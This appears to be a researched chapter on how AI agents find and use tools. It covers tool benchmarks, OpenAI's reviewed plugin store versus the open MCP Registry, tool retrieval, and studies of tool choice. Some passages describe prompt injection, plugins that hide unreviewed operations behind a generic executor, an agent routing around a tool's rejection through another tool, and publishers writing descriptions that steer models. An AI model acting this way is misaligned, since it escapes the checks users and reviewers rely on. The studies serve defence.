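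More recent scores come from models that already have a great deal of built-in knowledge. The Claude Mythos Preview figures below are from *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the Claude Mythos 5 figures are from readers' notes on Anthropic's *System Card* for that model.

| Humanity's Last Exam | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
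| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |

On 2,500 questions, chance can easily move a score by a point or two. The gains are too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the gains may be. Tools plausibly add less on this kind of test as models know more and reason better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Some of the 7.9-point gain may also come from Mythos Preview working longer, unless it had a similar token limit without tools. With tools, it could search the web, open pages, run code and use up to 3 million tokens on a question. Its earlier work was condensed every 50,000 tokens so that it could continue.

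Scores from different testers are even harder to compare. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53% on the exam when outsiders tested it, and refused 9% of the questions. Its score is below both Mythos 5 scores, and the shortfall is at least as large as the gain from tools. Subtracting one tester's without-tools score from another's with-tools score could therefore be badly misleading.

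### Changes that no text can make

Information and computation tools return text that could in principle have come from somewhere else. The user could copy the dentist's free slots into the conversation, and a larger model, a longer answer or a cleverer method could substitute for a computation tool. But text doesn't move an appointment until a person or program acts on it. Action tools therefore give a model a new kind of ability, while the other tools improve abilities it already had to some extent.

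Question-and-answer tests hardly measure what tools add to a model, because an answer can be right without anything changing outside the conversation. Comparing a model's scores with and without tools doesn't help much either. On a task like moving an appointment, every model scores zero without tools, so the "gain from tools" is just the score with tools.

How much tools add depends heavily on the model. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real tasks like those people hire freelancers to do. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's score rose from 17.9% with Fable 5.1 to 41.3% with Fable 5.2, two months later. If a model without tools could complete almost none of these tasks, the gain from tools more than doubled, most likely because the model got better at using them.

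For action, it is more informative to compare one set of tools with another. Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *TheMCPCompany*, did this in a simulated software company with working services for project management, code, chat and files. Language models played some of the employees. The researchers built MCP servers for these services and for Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, with 18,505 tools in total. They then gave six models 175 office tasks under three conditions:

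- In the **browser** condition, the agent used the services through a text-based web browser.
- With **tool search**, it had no browser and had to search the whole collection for the tools it needed.
- With **tools supplied**, it received a short list of tools that people had chosen for the task.

The agents could also run Python and other commands on a computer in all three conditions. The experiment therefore compares a general-purpose browser with specialised tools, and doesn't measure what an agent can do with no tools. The table gives the share of tasks completed and the average cost per task. The last row averages the six models.

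| Model | Browser | Tool search | Tools supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0%, $2.20 | 42.3%, $0.85 | 44.6%, $0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4%, $14.58 | 39.4%, $7.29 | 48.0%, $7.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9%, $5.02 | 39.4%, $2.75 | 47.4%, $2.13 |
| o3 | 22.9%, $1.17 | 37.1%, $0.83 | 40.6%, $0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0%, $1.72 | 27.4%, $0.75 | 36.0%, $0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6%, $0.41 | 22.9%, $0.26 | 38.9%, $0.17 |
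| Average | 29.5%, $4.18 | 34.8%, $2.12 | 42.6%, $1.89 |

Every model cost less to run with specialised tools than with a browser, mainly because a browser agent has to read whole pages, while a tool returns only what the agent asked for. The better results with tools therefore didn't come from spending more.

GPT-5 did best of the six models with a browser, completing 70 tasks. It completed 74 with tool search and 78 with tools supplied, though differences of four tasks could easily be chance. For GPT-5, specialised tools mostly reduced the cost of the same work, from $5.50 per completed task with the browser to about $2.01 with tool search. They made a much bigger difference to how many tasks o3 could complete. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse with tool search than with the browser because it often failed to find the right tools.

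The condition with tools supplied is best read as an upper limit, because a short list of the right tools saves the agent from searching and reveals part of the solution. For example, an agent given tools for listing a project's members and sending a direct message has a fair idea of what to do.

The browser results are also out of date, since the models tested are from 2025. Claude Fable 5 scores 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, according to the readers' notes on Anthropic's *System Card*. An agent that is good with a browser has less to gain from specialised tools, at least in the share of tasks it completes. It is harder to guess whether the tools would still save as much money, since an agent using a browser would still have to read the pages.

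The Azure test was harder, but it had no browser condition for comparison. Three of the models completed 9 of 10 simple tasks, such as deleting a particular resource. None completed more than one of the seven complex tasks, such as repairing a broken application, which require many dependent steps.

The 175 office tasks involved services the agent could also reach through a browser, which is the main limitation for judging what an open marketplace is worth. The experiment measures the effect of a better way to reach those services, so it can't show what an agent would gain from a service that has no usable website. The agents also didn't have to deal with strangers' tools. The researchers built or adapted all the servers themselves, mostly from the services' own documentation, and checked that the tasks were feasible, whereas an open registry also contains tools that are broken, duplicated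 or dishonest.

Success rates also leave out the damage an agent does along the way. During one of the Azure tasks, GPT-5 irreversibly deleted a virtual machine by mistake. A measure that counts only completed tasks gives that failure the same score as giving up without changing anything.

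## Choosing between a reviewed plugin store and an open registry

The dentist's software supplier now has good tool definitions and needs to get them to patients. It can submit them to a reviewed store, where the owner of a host checks each plugin before users can add it, or list them in an open registry, where anyone may publish and any host may choose which tools to use. The supplier can use the same server for both, but the rules about what the tools may do and the protection patients get will differ.

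### An open platform on paper, a store in practice

The ideas of a reviewed plugin store and an open registry both date from March 2023. *TaskMatrix.AI* (Liang, Wu et al., 2023), a position paper from Microsoft, proposed connecting a language model to millions of APIs through one platform. Developers would register, update and delete their own APIs, listing each one's name, inputs and description in a standard layout.

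In such a system, the model first writes an outline of the steps, which the user can edit. A selector then searches the platform for APIs that fit the outline, so the user never picks one. The model writes code that calls these APIs, and an executor runs it. The user's feedback helps train the model and the selector, and API developers use it to judge whether their documentation needs work.

Liang and colleagues wanted the executor to check that the code and its results matched the user's instructions. They did not have the platform approve publishers, so the system depends on the selector and the model to choose well among tools from unvetted publishers. Their working examples were much smaller than the system they envisioned. For example, one enlarges a picture using three APIs.

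OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a first set of plugins from twelve outside companies, including Expedia, OpenTable and Zapier, and invited more developers from a waiting list. Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and the host showed the model the documentation for only those plugins. According to an MIT Sloan guide, users could select up to three plugins per session, and ChatGPT decided whether to use them for each request.

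OpenAI had reason to go slowly, because its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which planted text makes the model follow someone else's instructions. When it announced plugins, OpenAI also predicted that open standards for connecting applications to AI would emerge, and MCP, one such standard, appeared 20 months later.

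### Why OpenAI withdrew the first plugins

The first store lasted about a year. OpenAI blocked new conversations with plugins on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its forum.

OpenAI said at the time that it was closing the plugin store because users and builders had taken up GPTs, its newer product. A GPT is a custom version of ChatGPT that anyone can make without writing code. Its maker can attach "actions", which call outside APIs, and OpenAI said these built on what it had learned from plugins. When OpenAI announced the closure, the plugin store held a little more than 1,000 plugins and the GPT store held hundreds of thousands of GPTs. Those counts exaggerate the difference, since a GPT can consist only of instructions, while a plugin needed a working API. In a statement quoted in Techopedia's *The End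 of ChatGPT Plugins*, OpenAI added that GPTs could do everything plugins could and included improvements that plugin users had requested.

Many people remember a different explanation, that hardly anyone wanted plugins. It goes back to a blog post, since taken down, in which Raza Habib, the head of the software company Humanloop, summarised a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dart, a company that made a plugin, the post said Altman thought plugins other than web browsing lacked "product-market fit" (strong demand from users). He also suggested that developers who thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. This second-hand account dates from around June 2023, nine months before the closure. It is decent evidence that OpenAI had doubts early on, but it isn't a statement of why the company closed the store.

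Commentators then guessed at why demand was weak. Rickard (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, suggested that GPT-4 picked the wrong plugins or failed to chain calls reliably, and that nobody had built a plugin people couldn't do without. Rickard also thought that a few clicks on a website were often easier than a chat. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, liked that last point, and reported using OpenAI's own browsing and code tools every day but finding no third-party plugin worth keeping.

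These guesses are reasonable, but they are based on personal experience, not OpenAI's usage data. The review process is not among the guessed causes, and OpenAI does not blame it either. So the first store's failure is weak evidence about whether reviewed stores work.

### From GPTs back to plugins

OpenAI replaced its format again in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025) presented apps that display interactive panels in a conversation and that ChatGPT can suggest when they seem relevant. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced a review process and a directory that December. The new apps connect through MCP, so a developer can use the same server for ChatGPT and other hosts.

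According to Alpic, a software vendor, OpenAI began a separate plugin collection for Codex, its coding agent, in March 2026, merged the ChatGPT and Codex teams in May, and later combined the apps directory and the Codex plugins into one catalogue, which brought back the name "plugins". According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can now contain connected apps, skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task) or both.

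OpenAI is retiring GPTs too. A user's forum post, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quotes an August help page from OpenAI stating that personal accounts can no longer create them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* announce the same restriction for most Enterprise workspaces from 26 October. Existing GPTs keep working until their retirement date, which OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* lists as 11 December 2026 in the standard case.

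Publishers that depend on one company's store are exposed to changes like these. The automation company Zapier had one of the first plugins in 2023 and lost it in 2024. Zapier has also stopped developing AI Actions, another of its products for connecting models to apps, and now sends users to its MCP server. An MCP server should be a safer investment, because it can still serve other hosts if OpenAI changes its store again.

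### Getting into OpenAI's store

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes the current procedure. The dentist's supplier would first prove its identity as a person or a company. It would also prove that it controls its server's web address by placing a code there for OpenAI to look up. Automated checks would then examine the plugin's listing, skills and tool definitions.

Next, people test the plugin. The supplier provides a login with sample patients, a video, five requests that the plugin should fulfil and three that it shouldn't. One of those three could be "Show me my neighbour's appointments". If the reviewers reject the plugin, they email the supplier a reason, and the supplier can appeal.

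That is better than at least one developer's experience with the first store. *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note* describes a seven-day wait for a rejection that gave no reason. The developer's logs showed no sign that anyone had tried the plugin.

Review continues after publication but is mostly automated. OpenAI scans each plugin's server every day. If the supplier rewrites a tool's description, the new version goes live once it passes the automated checks. If the checks flag a problem, users keep the old description, and any new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it.

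Because the server runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can change its code without changing the definitions that OpenAI approved. A tool that only listed free slots when it was reviewed could do something else a month later. The daily scan might miss the change, although OpenAI can remove the plugin once somebody notices.

### What the store allows

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* apply to every plugin in the public directory. Publishers may not use a plugin's description to tell the model to prefer it, disparage alternatives, or encourage the model to use it more widely than the user's request justifies. Users see only which tool the model chose, so they can't easily tell whether a boastful description led to that choice.

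OpenAI's labeling rules go further than the MCP format requires. They require `destructiveHint` to be true for anything irreversible, including sending messages that can't be taken back. The `book_appointment` tool texts the patient a confirmation, so its `false` label would probably have to change before submission. OpenAI no longer requires written justifications for these labels. An automated review now checks the labels, and publishers can appeal.

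Other rules keep whole kinds of service out:

- **Sales.** Plugins may sell only physical goods, and buyers normally pay on the seller's own website. Digital subscriptions, content and credits are out. Read literally, so is a fee for moving a dental appointment, since an appointment isn't a physical good.
- **Money.** Plugins may not carry out money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers or investment trades.
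- **Sensitive data.** Plugins may not process protected health information, a category in US law that probably includes a named patient's appointment for a filling. An American dentist's booking plugin might fail on this rule alone.
- **Connectors.** OpenAI says it can't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to other companies' services, including software that just passes requests through.

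OpenAI's published rules forbid trades and mention no exceptions, yet ChatGPT has an official plugin for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. OpenAI also advises users on what to do when a trade is pending. EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* reports that eligible US customers must approve each order. Perhaps OpenAI considers that safeguard good enough for a well-known partner. A smaller exchange couldn't tell from the rules whether it could get the same treatment.

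### One plugin for thousands of services

The rule on connectors matters most for an open marketplace, and it is a big change since 2023. Zapier advertised that its original plugin gave access to thousands of apps from inside ChatGPT, including Google Sheets and Slack. One approved plugin therefore gave users access to far more apps than there were plugins in the store, which had about 1,000 at the end.

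Between August and October 2026, OpenAI added a more technical rule against the same pattern. Every operation the model can call must appear as a separate tool, with its own description and labels. Publishers may not combine a search function with a "generic executor" to reach operations they haven't submitted for review.

Suppose a plugin offers two tools, `search_actions` and `run_action`. The first returns a list of available operations, such as booking a dentist or sending an invoice, and the second runs whichever one the model names. Reviewers see only two definitions, but the model can reach thousands of operations, and the plugin's owner can add more every day. An open action marketplace would work similarly, so the current rules should prevent anyone from bringing one into ChatGPT as a single reviewed plugin.

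Composio may have done this anyway. *How to connect Coinbase with ChatGPT*, a guide by the company, advertises access to more than 1,700 services through one connection, with software that searches for the tools relevant to each task. According to the guide, users install Composio from ChatGPT's plugin marketplace. This is the vendor's account, and OpenAI may have approved an arrangement that lists Composio's operations separately. But if the guide is accurate, either the rule is narrower than it looks or OpenAI doesn't apply it consistently.

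Users can also bypass the store. Zapier tells those with a personal ChatGPT plan to choose "Create custom MCP server", paste in an address and tick a box saying that they understand and want to continue. They can then use what Zapier counts as more than 9,000 apps and 40,000 actions. The connector rule therefore keeps this catalogue of unreviewed actions out of the public directory, but users can still connect ChatGPT to it if they decide to trust it.

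### What the official MCP Registry checks

The best-known open registry is the official MCP Registry, which the protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025. It lists each server's name, version and description but doesn't hold its code. Each entry also gives the server's location, which is either a web address or a package in a public code library such as npm or PyPI.

The registry does check who owns a name. Each name begins with a web domain written backwards or an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and publishers must prove that they control the domain or account. For example, only someone with access to the dentist supplier's domain can publish under it. If a server comes as a package, the registry also checks that the package includes the entry's name, which stops a stranger from claiming somebody else's software.

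These checks establish where a server comes from, but not that it works, that its description is accurate or that its owner is honest, and anyone can buy a domain. Under the moderation policy of late 2025, the maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but leave up buggy or insecure servers and near-copies of others. They rely on the code libraries and other catalogues to scan for security problems.

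This is looser than OpenAI's procedure because the registry has a different purpose. The maintainers intended it mainly as a common source for other catalogues, which would copy its entries and add their own tests, ratings or selection. A host that treats the raw list as a set of approved tools is misusing it.

### A package that travels, without its approval

MCP lets one server work in many hosts, but a plugin can also contain skills, icons and settings. Hosts used to require different layouts for these. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, is a common format for the whole package. It leaves marketplaces, permissions and trust to each host.

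OpenAI accepts packages in this format, and its documentation shows how the division works. A shortened version of the dentist supplier's file might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "practice-diary",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "description": "Lists, books and moves dental appointments.",
  "author": { "name": "Practice Diary Ltd" },
  "extensions": {
    "com.openai": {
      "review": {
        "test_cases": {
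          "negative": [
            {
              "description": "Another patient's data",
              "prompt": "Show me my neighbour's appointments."
            }
          ]
        },
        "commerce": false
      },
      "publication": { "countries": ["GB"] }
    }
  }
}
```

The first four fields mean the same to any host that supports the format. Everything under `com.openai` is only for OpenAI's store. That block contains a test for OpenAI's reviewers, a statement that the plugin sells nothing, and a list of countries where the plugin should appear. Another host can ignore the block and apply its own procedure. No field in the file can reliably show another store that OpenAI approved the plugin, because the publisher writes the file.

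The package itself may also need changes. OpenAI connects only one MCP server per plugin, although the format allows several. The format also lets a server identify callers with an API key (a secret code that works like a password), but OpenAI's submission form has no field for one. OpenAI won't accept packages with lifecycle hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in an agent's work, although users can install such packages by hand in the Codex desktop app.

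### The two arrangements compared

The table compares OpenAI's public directory with the official MCP Registry. Other stores and registries differ in detail.

| | Reviewed store | Open registry |
|---|---|---|
| Who may publish? | Verified people and companies whose plugins pass review | Anyone who can prove control of a domain or a GitHub account |
| Who may call the tools? | Users of ChatGPT and Codex, depending on plan, country and workspace | Users of any host that can connect, if the service accepts them |
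| Who picks the tool? | The user installs plugins, then the model chooses among them | Each host decides; an agent could search the whole list during a task |
| Who reviews it? | OpenAI, with automated checks and human testers | Nobody reviews behaviour; the registry checks ownership of names |
| What may it sell? | Physical goods only | Whatever the service and the law allow; the registry handles no payments |
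| Does it work in other hosts? | The server usually does, but the approval doesn't carry over | Yes, if the host supports MCP and the way the server runs |
| Who can remove it? | OpenAI, for all users of the directory; an administrator, for one workspace | The maintainers can remove the entry, but not shut down the server |

Reviewed stores and open registries differ less in who picks the tool than they did in 2023. ChatGPT users then enabled a few plugins for each conversation. Now ChatGPT automatically uses any installed plugin that seems relevant, and it can suggest new ones during a conversation. Users still limit which tools it can use by choosing what to install. In an open action marketplace that limit can disappear, because the agent may find and call a tool the user has never heard of.

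Deleting a plugin's entry from an open registry doesn't remove it from the hosts and catalogues that have already copied it. A store's owner controls the host as well as the list, so it can cut off a bad plugin for everybody at once. OpenAI also promises that an app loses access as soon as its user disconnects it. Removing or disconnecting a tool doesn't undo what it has already done.

### The case for a reviewed store

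Most people can't judge a tool definition and shouldn't have to. A reviewed store does this once for all its users. It can test a plugin with sample data, compare competing descriptions, and trace a dishonest publisher to a verified name. A patient who wants to move an appointment gains a lot from this review and loses little, if the store has a plugin for it.

The proviso matters because review takes time, and cautious rules exclude honest services along with risky ones, as the dentist example shows. The store's owner also has its own interests. OpenAI says plugins should do something its products don't already do, which is a fair way to avoid clutter but also gives it a reason to reject competitors. It may promote successful plugins in the directory or have ChatGPT suggest them, so its decisions affect competition for customers as well as safety.

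### The case for an open registry

A regional bus operator, a laboratory with unusual equipment or a supplier of dental software in one country can publish tools in an open registry the same day, without persuading a large company that a small service is worth including. Their tools can reach hosts that the publishers have never dealt with. If one host closes its store or bans a category of service, other hosts can still offer them.

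An open registry also lets different groups compete to review tools. One organisation could publish security scans, another could test whether tools do what they describe, and a hospital could maintain a list for medical use. No single company would then decide both which tools exist and which ones users see.

A common protocol reduces the number of connectors needed, but somebody still has to check whether each service can be trusted. If 10 hosts each review 1,000 services separately, that's 10,000 reviews, and most hosts will skip them. Sharing one reviewer would reduce the total to 1,000, but then a single mistake would affect all 10 hosts. An open registry without competent reviewers built on top of it mostly passes the risk to users, including the risk of deliberately malicious packages.

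### Private lists and other mixtures

A company can combine the two approaches by taking a few dozen servers from an open registry, testing them, and allowing its employees' agents to use only those. The agents can still search for and choose tools during a task, but every tool they can find has had some review by someone who knows the company's needs.

Administrators of a ChatGPT workspace can import a catalogue of plugins from a public or private GitHub repository and decide which members may install them. In Enterprise workspaces, members can use plugins by default, but they can't upload their own or create ones with MCP servers unless an administrator allows it. OpenAI gives a "Verified" badge to some plugins that it has reviewed for quality and reliability, but warns that the badge doesn't replace an organisation's own checks.

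Keeping such a list up to date is harder than making it. ChatGPT can synchronise an imported catalogue every day, so a harmful change would arrive as quickly as a repair. A careful company therefore approves particular versions and reviews each change before it enters the repository. This works for packages that run on the company's own machines, but less well for remote servers, whose owners can change the code at any time. The company therefore needs limits on what remote tools can do, as well as a list of those it trusts.

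A service can supply some of those limits itself, as Coinbase does. It offers both the official ChatGPT plugin, which asks the user to confirm orders, and a custom connection, which can trade without a confirmation for each order. The custom connection does more, including some kinds of trading the plugin leaves out. Coinbase applies the customer's own spending limits to orders from both and lets neither withdraw money from the account. A user who bypasses the store loses OpenAI's confirmation step but keeps the controls on Coinbase's servers, which neither the agent nor a prompt can change.

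## Finding the right tool among thousands

A host can show the model every tool on a short approved list, but an open registry has far too many tools for that. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assembled 552 working tools from 65 MCP servers. The tools' definitions came to more than 147,000 tokens, or about 266 per tool. At that rate, the 177,436 public tools in Stein's study would need about 47 million tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 has a limit of one million, which must also cover the user's request, earlier results and the model's own work.

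A long list can also make the model choose badly. Lei and colleagues gave models the same 250 tasks with only the servers each task needed, then with a fixed list of more than 220 tools, and then with all 552. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3%, 62.4% and 44.2%. Qwen3-235B-2507, an open Chinese model, scored 44.8%, 53.2% and 31.6%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably cope with longer lists.

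Qwen did better with 220 tools than with the minimal set, perhaps because extra tools offer another route when one fails. In one task, a tool rejected Sonnet 4's call because the model had put the wrong kind of value in an authorisation input. Sonnet 4 stopped there when it had only the minimal set, but with the longer list it completed the task by fetching the data with a general web tool. This also means that a refusal from one tool won't necessarily stop an agent that has hundreds of others.

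### Searching the catalogue

The usual solution is tool retrieval, in which the model starts with a search tool and loads other definitions only when it needs them:

1. Before any task begins, software indexes the name and description of every tool. A keyword index records the words. A meaning-based index turns each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
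2. The model turns the task into a query, such as "reschedule a dental appointment".
3. The search software compares the query with the index and ranks the tools.
4. The host loads the full definitions of the top few, and the model chooses among them.
5. If none fits, the model searches again. In the system that *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) describes, a repeated search skips the tools the agent already has and returns the next best ones.

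The ranking can use the server's description as well as the tool's. *LiveMCPBench* scores how closely each one matches the query and combines the two:

score = (server match × tool match) × the larger of the two

Suppose a garage's tool for moving appointments matches the dental query at 0.85, but its car-repair server matches at only 0.30. The dentist's tool matches at 0.80 and its server at 0.70. The garage's tool would rank first on tool descriptions alone. With the formula, the dentist's tool ranks first, scoring 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.45 against 0.30 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.22 for the garage's.

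*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that meaning-based search is weaker when the query is the exact name of an API, so its system also uses keyword search. If the embedding service fails, the system uses keywords alone, and if the whole index is missing, it shows the model every tool. A large registry couldn't show the model every tool, though this works for one company's catalogue.

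*Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that searches will miss poorly documented tools whichever embedding model they use. Poor documentation is common. Among the 10,831 MCP servers in *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), the descriptions gave wrong meanings for parameters in 3,449 and left out what the tools return in 3,093. A well-described tool may still not work. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 packaged servers at random from a census of 24,135 and tried to run them without repairs, but only 195 ran.

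### Does search help?

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a search tool that the company released in November 2025. The developer supplies all the tool definitions but marks most as deferred. At first, Claude's context contains only the search tool, which takes about 500 tokens, and any tools the developer has kept loaded. A search then typically adds three to five definitions, or about 3,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, with more than 50 tools, this reduced the total from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

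Accuracy also improved on Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks, and it has an interest in the feature looking good. The newer model gained less, as we'd expect if better models are harder to confuse. Anthropic sees less benefit when there are fewer than ten tools or when every session uses all of them, and it recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded.

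Lei and colleagues tested search by having each model describe the servers it needed and then loading the five closest matches. Qwen3-235B-2507 scored 39.4% this way, compared with 31.6% when it was shown all 552 tools. It scored 53.2% with a list of 220 tools, but the researchers had built that list from the servers the tasks required, so it always contained the right tools. Nobody can prepare such a list for requests that haven't arrived yet, so the comparison with all 552 tools is fairer.

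Still, a missed tool is costly. In TheMCPCompany's office tasks, agents that had to search also completed fewer tasks than agents with the right tools supplied. *LiveMCPBench* examined this kind of failure in more detail, with 95 everyday tasks and a collection of 70 servers and 527 tools. The agent could search and call tools as often as it liked. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of twelve models at 79%, while most scored between 30% and 50%. (A language model did the grading and agreed with people about four times in five.)

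People then classified the failures of the two Claude models. Half were retrieval errors, in which the model wrote a sensible query but the search software missed a suitable tool. For example, one task was to convert a YouTube video to MP3. A tool in the collection could do it, but it was described as extracting audio tracks, and the software didn't match that description to the query. Another 13% were bad queries, such as a request for one tool to both summarise the news and save it as a PDF, when the collection had a separate tool for each. The rest were mostly wrong inputs and problems such as network timeouts.

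These scores are out of date, since even Sonnet 4 is more than a year old. A newer model might notice that a search had failed and try "extract audio" instead, but it can't do much if no reasonable wording brings up the tool. Retrieval tests are also small compared with a real registry. One of the larger ones, MCP-Zero, searches 2,797 tools, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

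### How many tools to show

A longer list of results is more likely to include a suitable tool, but it uses more tokens and gives the model more chances to choose wrongly. In *LiveMCPBench*, Sonnet 4 completed 64% of tasks when each search returned one tool and 79% when it returned five. Returning ten brought no improvement, probably because suitable tools missing from the top five were seldom in the top ten either. The best number isn't necessarily five for every system. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* retrieves 50 at a time from 1,897 tools, for recent models such as GPT-6-Luna.

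Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, argue that the usual way of scoring a search hides the cost of long lists. Typically, a search succeeds if at least one suitable item appears in the results. But if the list is long enough, a random selection will nearly always succeed too. Their measure, bits over random, compares the two:

bits over random = log₂(observed success rate ÷ success rate of a random list)

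Each bit means that the search is twice as good as chance. They apply it to Anthropic's example of 58 tools from five servers, which take about 55,000 tokens, and assume that 4 of the 58 suit the task. For a random list of five tools, the chance that all five are unsuitable is

(54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) ÷ (58 × 57 × 56 × 55 × 54) ≈ 0.69

so the list includes a suitable tool 31% of the time. A perfect search succeeds every time and scores log₂(1 ÷ 0.31) ≈ 1.7 bits. The same calculation for longer lists gives:

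| Tools shown | Random list succeeds | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

A search that returns 20 of these 58 tools could therefore report 100% success while doing little better than a lottery.

The arithmetic is right, but Repantis and colleagues draw too much from it. They suggest that the score's collapse to zero explains why agents with many tools pick the wrong one. The score describes the list, not the model's choice from it. A model that reads all 58 definitions and picks a suitable tool has done what a random pick would do only 4 times in 58, a gain of 3.9 bits. Experiments are needed to show whether long lists make models choose worse, and Repantis and colleagues say that the tool case still needs tests with real agents. In a small test they ran with documents, a model's accuracy at classifying them fell from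 66% to 50% with one search method, and from 68% to 58% with another, when it received 100 search results instead of 10.

The paradox also mainly affects small catalogues. If 4 tools in 10,000 are suitable, a random list of five includes one about 0.2% of the time, and a perfect search scores 9 bits. In an open marketplace, a high success rate on a short list is therefore very unlikely to come from chance.

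### Decoys that reveal a bad choice

Once the right tool is on the list, the model still has to pick it. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted decoys among 12 ordinary tools to find out why models pick the wrong one. Each decoy copies a real tool but has one flaw, chosen so that a call to the decoy points to a particular mistake. Eight models attempted 120 tasks with and without decoys, for a total of 8,640 runs. For each type of decoy, the table gives the share of tasks in which a model called it when it was present.

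| Flaw in the decoy | Six commercial models | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Boasts of power the task doesn't need | 21.6% | 19.7% |
| Needs a login that it doesn't mention | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| Covers only one special case, such as one city | 2.7% | 10.6% |
| Returns old, stored data | 2.1% | 14.4% |
| Has an outdated version or date | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Requires an input the agent can't supply | 0.8% | 24.5% |

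The small open model, Llama, was susceptible to every trap. The commercial models mostly used descriptions to avoid stale or unusable tools, but many tended to choose tools with boastful descriptions. When asked to convert five miles to kilometres, GPT-4.1 called `advanced_convert_units` instead of the ordinary converter. The tool's description advertised "research-grade" accuracy.

On average, Claude Opus 4.8 made 1% of its calls in a task to decoys, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for GPT-4.1. Price and size were poor predictors of performance, since Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Runs in which the model switched to a real tool after calling a decoy succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 16% for runs in which it didn't.

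It is debatable whether calling the converter with the boastful description is a mistake. If two tools cost the same and one is described as more accurate, choosing it is reasonable unless the claim is false. The model can judge only by the description, which the publisher wrote.

### When publishers compete to be picked

In a marketplace that charges per call, a publisher earns money each time a model picks its tool, and changing the tool's description costs almost nothing. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such changes by offering models two copies of the same tool, one with an edited description. They listed the copies in both orders because GPT-4.1 used the first of two identical tools correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

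One edit added a sentence to a tool's description saying that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy 7.5 times as often as the original. Saying that the tool was "actively maintained" gave a ratio of 4.3, and a combination of edits gave 12. Honest, helpful additions had much less effect, with a usage example giving a ratio of only 1.13. The edits did not harm the user here because both copies worked identically, but the same sentences could be added to the description of a worse tool.

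Models also have preferences that no publisher planned. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, took 10 groups of five real APIs that do the same job, such as weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. Their measure of bias is the share of choices that would have to move for every API to get an equal share:

bias = ½ × the sum of |each API's share − 1/5|

If one API gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4. A model's score is the average of this figure and the same figure calculated for positions in the list. The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38, and several tended to favour the same APIs, so a publisher that loses out with one model may lose out with most of them.

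Blankenstein and colleagues found that the best predictor of an API's share was how closely its description matched the request. Promotional wording made little consistent difference. This seems to contradict Faghih and colleagues, but they changed one thing at a time, while Blankenstein and colleagues compared descriptions as publishers had written them, where many things vary at once. Familiarity also matters, since extra training on text saturated with one API's documentation raised the rate at which a small model chose that API from 0.6% to 12.8%. Publishers may therefore gain from filling the web with text about their tools before the next model trains on it.

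More recently, Wang (2026) studied how this can harm users in *Advertising to Agents*, offering two small OpenAI models pairs of tools in which one was sometimes unfit for the job. Praise never led the models to choose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too small for the task, praise raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16% to 51%. With a 300 MB file to handle, the model chose a tool limited to 5 MB half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it.

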